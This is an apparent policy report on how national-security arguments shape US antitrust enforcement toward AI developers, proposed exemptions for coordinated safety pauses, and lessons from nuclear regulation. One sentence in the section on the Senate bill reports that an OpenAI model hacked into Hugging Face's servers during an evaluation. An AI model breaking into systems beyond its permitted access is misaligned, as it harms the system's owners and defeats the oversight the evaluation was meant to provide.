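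Qualcomm asked an appeals court to suspend the order until it had heard the appeal. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against the FTC, which O'Keefe calls an "extraordinary move". It argued that the order would reduce the company's research spending and weaken the United States against China in 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks. The Defense and Energy departments also provided statements supporting Qualcomm, according to the law firm Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Sweeping Injunction Against Qualcomm* (2020). The FTC replied that these arguments had no place in modern antitrust law, and that more competition would bring more innovation anyway.

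The appeals court suspended part of Koh's order in August 2019, citing the two departments' statements. As with a preliminary injunction, the court had to consider the public interest, so security could count for more than in a ruling on whether Qualcomm had broken the law. The court also had doubts about Koh's reasoning. According to another law firm, Crowell & Moring, it wrote that her decision was either "a trailblazing application of the antitrust laws" or an overreach.

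A year later the appeals court reversed Koh unanimously. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Qualcomm's Patent Licensing Program Does Not Violate US Antitrust Law* lists three grounds:

- Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its patents to competing chip makers.
- Its royalty rates were not unlawfully anticompetitive.
- Its refusal to sell chips without a licence did not undermine competition in the relevant markets.

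These are ordinary antitrust reasons, and Qualcomm might well have won without any mention of China. The security statements mainly helped it keep its business model during the appeal. A similar delay could matter more in AI, where several generations of models can come out in a year.

### HPE, Juniper and Huawei

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second and third largest suppliers of wireless networks to large organisations in the United States, after Cisco. Juniper had raised its North American share from under 2% to nearly 11% in five years. The government's expert calculated that the merger would add 343 points to the concentration index and bring it to 3,874, more than twice the level above which the agencies presume harm. But on 27 June, less than two weeks before the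 trial, the department settled.

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a month later that intelligence officials had persuaded the department to allow the merger by arguing that it would help American business compete with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. A source told Fortune (2025) that officials saw the combined company as a "bulwark" in markets that Huawei might otherwise dominate. The department confirmed that the intelligence agencies had raised security concerns directly with its leaders, according to MLex's *HPE-Juniper resolution based on merits, considered national security concerns, US DOJ says* (2025).

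The Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after a scandal over an earlier merger settlement, requires a judge to approve a settlement like this. Twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the proceedings and questioned participants under oath. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what they learned.

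HPE had hired lobbyists with connections to the administration. In May 2025, one of them and HPE's chief operating and legal officer met the deputy director of the CIA and the Defense Department's head of policy. In late June, the director of the CIA and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE. At least some of the security case therefore began with HPE, which stood to gain from it.

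The Antitrust Division wanted HPE to sell the Juniper business that competed with HPE's own. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software instead, but the division rejected the offer as inadequate. Slater told HPE that she did not think creating a national champion, a large domestic firm that the state protects, would make the country safer. HPE then appealed to the department's senior leaders, complaining that the division was not taking the security benefits seriously, and reached a settlement within about three weeks. HPE agreed to license the software and to sell Instant On, a business with 0.1% of the market.

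The department fired two of Slater's deputies in July 2025. Slater resigned the following February after the White House asked her to leave, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026).

On 12 August 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts approved the settlement. He found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials and that the department should have disclosed the other remedies it had considered. He also had "little doubt" that the merger could lessen competition. But he could not block the merger itself. If he rejected the settlement, the government could drop its case and let the merger go through without conditions. The government could also lose at trial, because the merged company would have about 27% of the market and courts generally presume harm at 30% or more.

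Pitts did not rely on any security benefit in approving the settlement, so the claim about Huawei remains untested in court. The claim is hard to weigh against the harm because American customers would bear the loss of competition, while much of the promised gain lay abroad. It is also unclear how much the security argument contributed to the settlement, compared with the lobbying or the weaknesses of the government's case, which some of the division's own staff may have advised against bringing. The states can still bring their own case, but Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts doubted whether the act could still serve as a check on the department's settlements.

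O'Keefe's trend looks different with later cases added, along with two defence mergers that the study left out.

| Conflict since the mid-1970s | What security or foreign policy officials wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1974–82 | An end to the suit | AT&T gave up its local companies |
| Transatlantic airlines, 1984 | An end to a dispute with Britain over a price-fixing investigation | Reagan stopped the investigation |
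| Boeing–Lockheed rocket venture, 2006 | Approval | The FTC allowed it with conditions |
| Aerojet–Rocketdyne, 2013 | Approval | The FTC dropped its case |
| Defense Department proposal, 2015–16 | Power to block mergers | The department withdrew it |
| Qualcomm, 2019–20 | Suspension of the court's order | The court suspended part of it, and the FTC later lost |
| HPE–Juniper, 2025 | Approval | The Justice Department settled on terms that its antitrust staff had opposed |

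Officials wanted leniency in six of these cases and got at least some in five. The sample isn't representative, since a case is more likely to attract attention when security arguments have made a difference, but it does undercut the idea that economic arguments have been prevailing over security ones. O'Keefe had warned that that trend might reverse if national security regained the importance it had in the twentieth century.

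### Does competing with China require large companies?

HPE's argument about Huawei is one version of a broader claim that American technology companies must stay large to compete with China's. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook both made this claim in response to calls for breakups. It is easy to apply to AI because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. A breakup might leave two companies that could each afford only half as much, and Chinese developers could then take the lead.

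Sitaraman (2020), in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, replied that the largest American companies were working with China as much as competing with it. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, for example, and Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government. He argued that a few giants that depend on Chinese customers give Beijing leverage over the United States, whereas in a market with many companies, some would stay out of China. He admitted that a monopolist might in theory be rich enough to do without Chinese sales, but he saw no sign of this. He also thought that concentration would slow innovation and leave the government dependent on a few contractors.

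The point about ties to China applies less to today's frontier developers. Anthropic, for example, barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025. The point about dependence has held up better, since the Defense Department came to regret relying on a single model.

Antitrust officials from both parties have rejected the argument for national champions. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in 2024 that protecting them slows innovation (Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024)). Slater, whom President Trump appointed, complained in April 2025 that AI companies were asking for something like "a de facto exemption from the antitrust laws" (PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025)). She noted that the government kept enforcing antitrust law during the Second World War, and that AT&T had once claimed its breakup would undermine the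 fight against the Soviet Union.

Slater's wartime example is only partly right, because Roosevelt suspended most antitrust cases. The end of the Cold War shows that breaking up AT&T was not fatal, but it doesn't show that the breakup helped. Her better evidence is what followed the breakup, including much cheaper long-distance calls and a competitive wireless industry. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, also credited the earlier AT&T settlement with starting the independent semiconductor industry.

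China's own AI industry is a poor example for advocates of national champions, because it looks more like the crowded market that Slater and Sitaraman recommend. This debate is mostly about innovation and national strength, so either side could win it without showing that a large company tests its models carefully or that smaller rivals would test theirs better.

### Enforcement towards AI developers

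The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under President Biden, to make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for the FTC to change or cancel past orders that had this effect. The review covers the FTC's consumer protection work as well as its competition work. In December 2025, for example, the FTC cancelled a consumer protection order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews.

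In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he counted at least five frontier developers and welcomed how they kept overtaking each other on benchmarks. This is good evidence that they compete to build the most capable model, but not much evidence of whether they also compete on safety or how many of them could supply a classified network.

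The agencies have still pursued antitrust matters involving AI. In September 2025 a court ordered Google, which had illegally monopolised internet search, to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Slater welcomed the ruling as a way to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI. Agencies seldom announce their investigations, so any public list of open cases is incomplete. According to press reports in 2025, the FTC was continuing a broad inquiry into Microsoft that covered its AI business, and the Justice Department was examining whether Google had arranged a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI to avoid merger review.

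Slater's departure probably made enforcement less likely. Hoffman (2026), in *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers*, took it as proof that the White House's friendlier approach to business had won. But the administration's case for restraint towards AI is largely economic, based on the claims that the market is competitive and that intervention could slow it down. HPE made a security argument, claiming that a particular merger would strengthen the country against China.

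### Breaking up a developer without breaking its safeguards

If the government did win an antitrust case against a frontier developer, a court would have to choose a remedy. *AI Antitrust and National Security*, a research project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examines how to choose one without disrupting systems or oversight that national security depends on. The project considers only what happens after a company has lost. The institute does not argue that AI companies should escape antitrust law or that security should override competition.

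Antitrust remedies can create security risks. If a court split a developer in two and gave both halves its best model, twice as many companies would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The team that tests the model for dangerous abilities might end up in one half, and staff with security clearances in the other. If a court instead ordered the developer to give competitors access to the model, they might watch for misuse less closely than the developer does. A data-sharing order could expose information about how government customers use the model.

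A dominant company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate these dangers. Slater warned that monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for keeping data from competitors, and they could use safety in the same way. In the search case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, even though selling shares would have been much less disruptive than splitting up a developer's staff and models.

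AT&T's breakup shows that a court can address a specific security problem and still break up a company. The 1982 settlement required the newly independent local telephone companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. A court that divided an AI developer could likewise require each half to show that it can secure the weights and run its own safety tests before receiving the model.

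## Whether rival developers may agree to slow down

Antitrust law can also hinder caution. Developers could relieve the pressure to release early by agreeing to test for longer. But competitors who agree to release less, or to release later, are acting much like a cartel that cuts production to raise prices.

### Sharing, testing and pausing

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by their overall effect on competition, an approach called the *rule of reason*. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, regardless of any justification. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examines how these rules would apply to cooperation on AI safety.

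Sharing information about threats usually carries little legal risk. One developer might warn others about a new trick for getting models to help with a weapon, or describe an accident it narrowly avoided. The legal danger arises if the developer also reveals a release date or a planned price, because rivals can then compete less hard without a formal agreement.

Developers could also write safety tests together, run them on each other's models or share computing power for them. Felstead expects most of this work to be lawful under the rule of reason. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would still be fixing prices,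 even if they did so to fund more safety research.

An agreement to delay or limit models is much riskier. Felstead analyses "coordinated pausing", a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once adequate precautions were in place. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves.

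| Arrangement | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to pause after a failed test | High, because it looks like a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose warning about any developer's model makes all of them pause | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
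| Legal requirement | Nothing, because a law or regulation makes them pause | None |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were its own decisions, so they raised no antitrust problem. Its charter might raise one, because it promises that the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable general AI before OpenAI does. The company could stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to accept OpenAI's help, and Felstead thinks this might turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

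The best argument for the shared auditor comes from a 1984 case about college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised games because a league cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some rules. A company could argue that frontier AI also needs some common rules to be a viable product. But the colleges lost because the Court found that the limits harmed competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Court rejected such an argument from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding.

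Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private companies can all sue, so a sympathetic federal official cannot remove the risk. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. He testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

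Companies have an interest in blaming the law for their failure to cooperate, and Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also contribute to that failure. As of 2025, no frontier developer appeared to have asked the Justice Department whether a particular safety agreement would be acceptable.

### Legal routes that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally provides. Designing safety tests together would probably qualify, but a joint pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.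 The act also protects only work under a contract, so it offers little help to a researcher who has just found a danger and wants to call someone at a rival company.

Companies can instead describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*. The department may answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter does not stop the department or anyone else from suing later. The process often takes months, and a company might reasonably fear that asking will attract an investigation.

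The agencies also used to offer general guidance. Their 2000 guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition, such as those between companies that together held no more than 20% of a market. The largest AI developers would have struggled to qualify as a group. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to permitting a joint pause. It lets the president approve *voluntary agreements* between companies that "help provide for the national defense". A company that acts under one has a defence if someone brings an antitrust case. Felstead mentions this route only briefly, as a subject for future research, but the act contains unusually detailed safeguards:

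- The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
- Government officials run the meetings at which companies develop the agreement, and keep a transcript.
- The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding.
- The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

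"National defense" has a broad meaning here. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. An agreement to delay a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fit fairly easily. It would be harder to justify delaying a model because it gave teenagers harmful advice, even if all the developers thought it needed more testing. The executive would also have to want the delay, and the Defense Department has mostly been asking developers for fewer restrictions.

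Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can authorise developers to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but when private companies coordinate, the state must set a clear policy and actively supervise them. In 2015 the court refused a North Carolina dental board this exemption from antitrust law. Practising dentists controlled the board and, without real state supervision, had used it to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening.

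Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like these leave developers more room to coordinate than the debate about a new exemption suggests. His argument is persuasive for testing and research, but for an urgent joint delay, every route requires either a slow official process or a government that already agrees with the companies.

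### How a safety exemption became a security bill

Congress had already solved a similar problem in cybersecurity. Companies were reluctant to warn competitors about hackers, even after the antitrust agencies told them in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 therefore exempted sharing information about cyber threats from that law. In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, used the same approach to draft an exemption covering the risks of frontier AI models. The draft would protect companies that share information or help each other, but it does not mention joint delays.

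Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, went further in June 2026 with an amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 that also protected companies coordinating a delay. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter on pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Employees of competing companies face little legal risk in signing a letter together, but their employers would face far more if they agreed on a common pace.

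On 13 July senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a matching one in the House.

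The Senate bill lists six kinds of risk, including loss of human control over an AI system, serious damage to infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and theft or copying of a model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could share information and assistance to deal with these risks. They could also agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, as long as they first told the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction. Limits on testing can make AI safer because tests can themselves cause accidents. In 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

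To use the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of the action to have any other purpose. This could be hard to prove, because a joint delay that reduces a risk may also protect each company's sales. Cautious lawyers might still advise against such a delay.

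Between June and late July, theft by a foreign adversary moved from fifth in the list of risks, in Latta's amendment and the senators' first version, to first in the bill. The sponsors also added distillation. The office of Sen. Jim Banks announced the bill as a way to help American companies "Combat Chinese Espionage". The risk of losing control over AI stayed in the text, so the new emphasis made the bill sound more like a security measure without removing its safety provisions.

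The government's power to intervene narrowed over the same weeks. Latta's amendment required companies to notify both the Justice Department and the FTC, and either agency could have asked a court to stop companies it found to be "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The Senate bill leaves out the FTC. If companies prove that their purpose was genuine, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their plan would probably increase the listed risks overall, even if the plan would severely harm competition.

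Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. However, the Schiff–Banks amendment had only been available for floor consideration since July, and the Senate had not voted on it. Congress had not passed the defence bill by mid-November, when Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that it would probably come up in the session after the elections. The exemption was therefore still a proposal.

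### The argument over a slowdown

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development. A "moat" in business is a barrier that protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing them of using safety to entrench their position.

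Republican senators had already reacted angrily. On 15 September Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status" (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Cruz added that they should stop if they thought they were about to destroy the world. Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together".

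Cruz's advice was legally sound, because each company can stop on its own. But the companies want an agreement because stopping alone is commercially risky, and the advice didn't address that risk.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned why they wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on cooperation, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. A company could also sincerely want both regulation and a private agreement, for example if it expected regulation to take years and wanted limits in the meantime.

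OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause if Chinese developers joined it. For years it had also been among the developers asking the government to address antitrust concerns about cooperation. An American antitrust exemption would meet only part of OpenAI's condition, because it could not make a Chinese developer stop. It also would not protect anyone from European competition law.

The administration accepted some kinds of cooperation between developers. In April it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Google, which supported the Schiff–Banks bill, praised it for helping companies share threat intelligence and develop common standards, according to Capitol Releases. Framing AI as a security issue had therefore won support for cooperation against foreign copying, but much less for slowing down American companies.

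### Joint restraint or a cartel

Supporters of an exemption can point to cases where acting alone would achieve little. A developer might want to release a powerful new model only to trusted customers at first, so that those customers can fix weaknesses in their software before criminals exploit them. If another American company releases a similar model to everyone, the delay is wasted. Chinese developers could also copy the second model's abilities through distillation. Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

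A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before their release. Several developers might be willing to allow 90 days, but only if their rivals waited too. Treating AI as a national security asset could directly help safety by giving companies a legal reason to accept a delay that would otherwise put them at a competitive disadvantage.

The same delay could be very profitable for the companies that agree to it. A developer with a popular model would keep selling it during a pause, while a rival about to overtake it would lose its chance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

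This suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research programme on air pollution to delay the introduction of pollution controls. The companies, which had presented the programme as cooperation for the public good, settled without admitting the charge. An outsider would have found it hard to tell whether they were solving the problem together or agreeing not to compete to solve it first.

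An agreement among AI developers to pause could collapse, as a cartel can, if a newcomer refused to join and took the members' customers. But newcomers might have to comply if the members persuaded the government to turn their private limits into regulation. That would improve safety if the limits were necessary, but it would benefit the incumbents either way. A security purpose can also make later antitrust enforcement harder, as it did with the oil companies that joined the Iranian consortium in the 1950s.

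Outsiders cannot reliably judge a company's motives, so the terms of an agreement matter more. The Senate bill is stricter than the Defense Production Act about which dangers qualify, but looser about most other things.

| Feature | Senate bill | Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six listed risks | Threats to national defence, broadly defined |
| Government presence | Advance notice of a delay, but no approval | Officials run the meetings, and the government must approve the agreement |
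| Published terms | The Justice Department must keep notices secret | The attorney general publishes a finding on the agreement |
| End date | None, for either the exemption or a delay | Five years, unless renewed |

A narrow scope makes it harder to present an ordinary commercial agreement as a safety measure. The bill's scope is fairly narrow, although "loss of control" could cover many different failures. An official attending the companies' discussions could notice if they moved from dangerous abilities to customers. The Justice Department would be less likely to detect this from a written notice that the companies had prepared themselves.

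Talks about safety rarely require companies to discuss prices or divide up customers. The office of Sen. Adam Schiff says the bill would keep price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation illegal. However, the bill's explicit ban on these practices covers only sharing information and assistance, not agreements to delay. Companies that discussed prices would struggle to prove that safety was their only purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the ban on price-fixing to agreements to delay. The ban on boycotts would be harder to extend, because releasing a model only to trusted customers deliberately excludes everyone else.

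An end date would make the companies justify a longer delay with new evidence. Felstead similarly suggests that Congress could amend the research act to allow pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. The Defense Production Act's five-year limit would be far too long for a delay to a single model.

The government has good reason to keep some details secret, because a notice might explain how to misuse a model. But an attacker would gain little from knowing how long a delay lasts or which kinds of model it covers. If the government keeps those details secret too, a startup cannot tell whether its largest competitors have agreed to be careful or to keep it out of the market.

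## Whether a regulator can promote an industry and police it

A law that made developers pause would avoid the antitrust problem, but an official would still have to enforce it. That official may find it hard to be strict if the government also wants the industry to grow quickly. An agency has a *dual mandate* when it must both promote an industry and regulate its safety. *Regulatory independence* is a regulator's ability to make decisions against the wishes of the industry and the officials who promote it. In the United States, a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power for twenty years before Congress broke it up.

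### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to control nuclear weapons and materials. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, partly so that the United States would not fall behind the Soviet Union in nuclear electricity. The AEC now had to encourage these companies and decide whether their reactors were safe, while still making bombs.

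The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be confident that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC kept the report from the public and granted a construction permit anyway, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the advisers' reports to be public. Labour unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

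A longer dispute concerned emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if a broken pipe drains the cooling water. An emergency core cooling system floods the fuel with water to replace what was lost. Engineers could expect the containment buildings of the first small reactors to hold in the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. By the mid-1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and experts no longer trusted the building to survive a meltdown. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale.

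In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested the idea on a model with a vessel nine inches wide. Most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated fuel. The AEC considered the model too small to prove much and kept licensing reactors under interim rules, which allowed the metal tubes around the fuel to reach 2,300°F. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, led the objections. Hearings on the rules ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages.

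Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that the industry's cooling calculations were unreliable. The hearings also drew attention to the research budget. The division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety research, and its head, Milton Shaw, had favoured work on a future type of reactor over safety tests for the type companies were already building. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F and required more cautious calculations.

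The emergency systems worked better than the critics had feared. In December 1978 engineers drained the coolant from a test reactor in Idaho, and the fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted. The AEC may therefore have been right about the engineering. But it had licensed dozens of reactors before anyone ran this experiment, and the officials promoting reactors had decided how soon to run it. A dual mandate can weaken safety by letting promoters decide what to study, even if no one orders an inspector to ignore a danger.

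### What the 1974 split fixed

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Weapons and reactor development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Supporters of nuclear power also had reasons to want the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, the White House wanted an agency devoted to energy supply, and a separate regulator could win more public trust.

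The split solved the research problem by giving the NRC its own safety research office. Its commissioners were also no longer responsible for the industry's growth. But most of its regulatory staff and rules came directly from the AEC.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the NRC did not make sure that operators at other plants learned from the mistake. In March 1979 much the same sequence melted about half the fuel at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC.

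In 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The NRC had by then been separate from the promoters of nuclear power for 27 years, so a regulator can worry about an industry's profits even when it has no duty to promote that industry.

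The split mostly exempted military work, so the dual mandate survived longest where national security was the main concern. The Department of Energy continued to make weapons and oversee safety at its own weapons plants, and the NRC has no authority over the navy's reactors. In 1989 the FBI raided one of the weapons plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the plant's contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

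### National security returns to nuclear licensing

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. The most relevant here is the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), titled *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Trump presented abundant energy as a matter of national and economic security, and nuclear power as a way to reduce dependence on rival countries and supply electricity for AI. The target was to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's guide to the order, *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

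The order contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the few it has authorised since. Regulation explains only part of this decline. Construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s while demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and many cancelled reactors they had ordered.

Trump gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules. The new rules are supposed to balance safety with "the benefits of nuclear energy for our economy and national security", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). This restores part of the NRC's old dual mandate. It may also conflict with existing law, since an appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC cannot consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate, and can consider it only for safety measures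 beyond that level.

The NRC must now decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. The White House enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants, so once the NRC reaches the cap, it has to finish the review without charging for the extra hours. Staff could still reject an unsafe design on time, but they would have a financial reason not to pursue a doubt that came up late. The White House also ordered staff cuts at the NRC.

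Reactors that the Defense or Energy Department has already tested get a faster route to NRC approval. The NRC is supposed to consider only the new risks of civilian use, without repeating the departments' safety work. An agency that wants a reactor for a military base could therefore settle many of the safety questions about a design that companies later sell for civilian use.

The NRC responded that it "will comply with White House directives", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025). Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a legal cause. A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer.

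Licensing has become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. A 2024 law that also pushed the NRC to work faster may explain part of the speedup. The effect on safety will take much longer to measure, because the final rules were due in November 2026 and no reactor licensed under them could have been running by the end of that year.

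### Why a president can now dismiss regulators

To make agencies independent, Congress has put groups of commissioners in charge and given them staggered fixed terms, so that a new president could not replace them all at once. It has usually also limited how many commissioners could belong to one party. The NRC, for example, has five commissioners with five-year terms, and the FTC has five with seven-year terms.

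Fixed terms do little to protect a regulator's independence if the president can end them early. Congress therefore allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and it gave commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the same protection. Having its own source of income can also make an agency more independent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, pays its costs from its own income. The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still sets its budget.

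In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner. Her dismissal letter described her service as inconsistent with the administration's priorities and did not accuse her of any of those failings, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. A district court ordered the government to reinstate her, relying on the 1935 decision *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court had allowed limits on dismissing FTC commissioners in that case because it saw their work as partly like a court's and partly like a legislature's, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

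The Supreme Court overruled that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the president control of the executive branch, so Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The protection for NRC commissioners uses the same wording and is very unlikely to survive.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In a companion case about Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, the justices voted 5–4 to uphold the limits on dismissal, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts cited the founders' belief that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Someone could make a similar argument about reactor safety, but the Court did not extend the exception to it.

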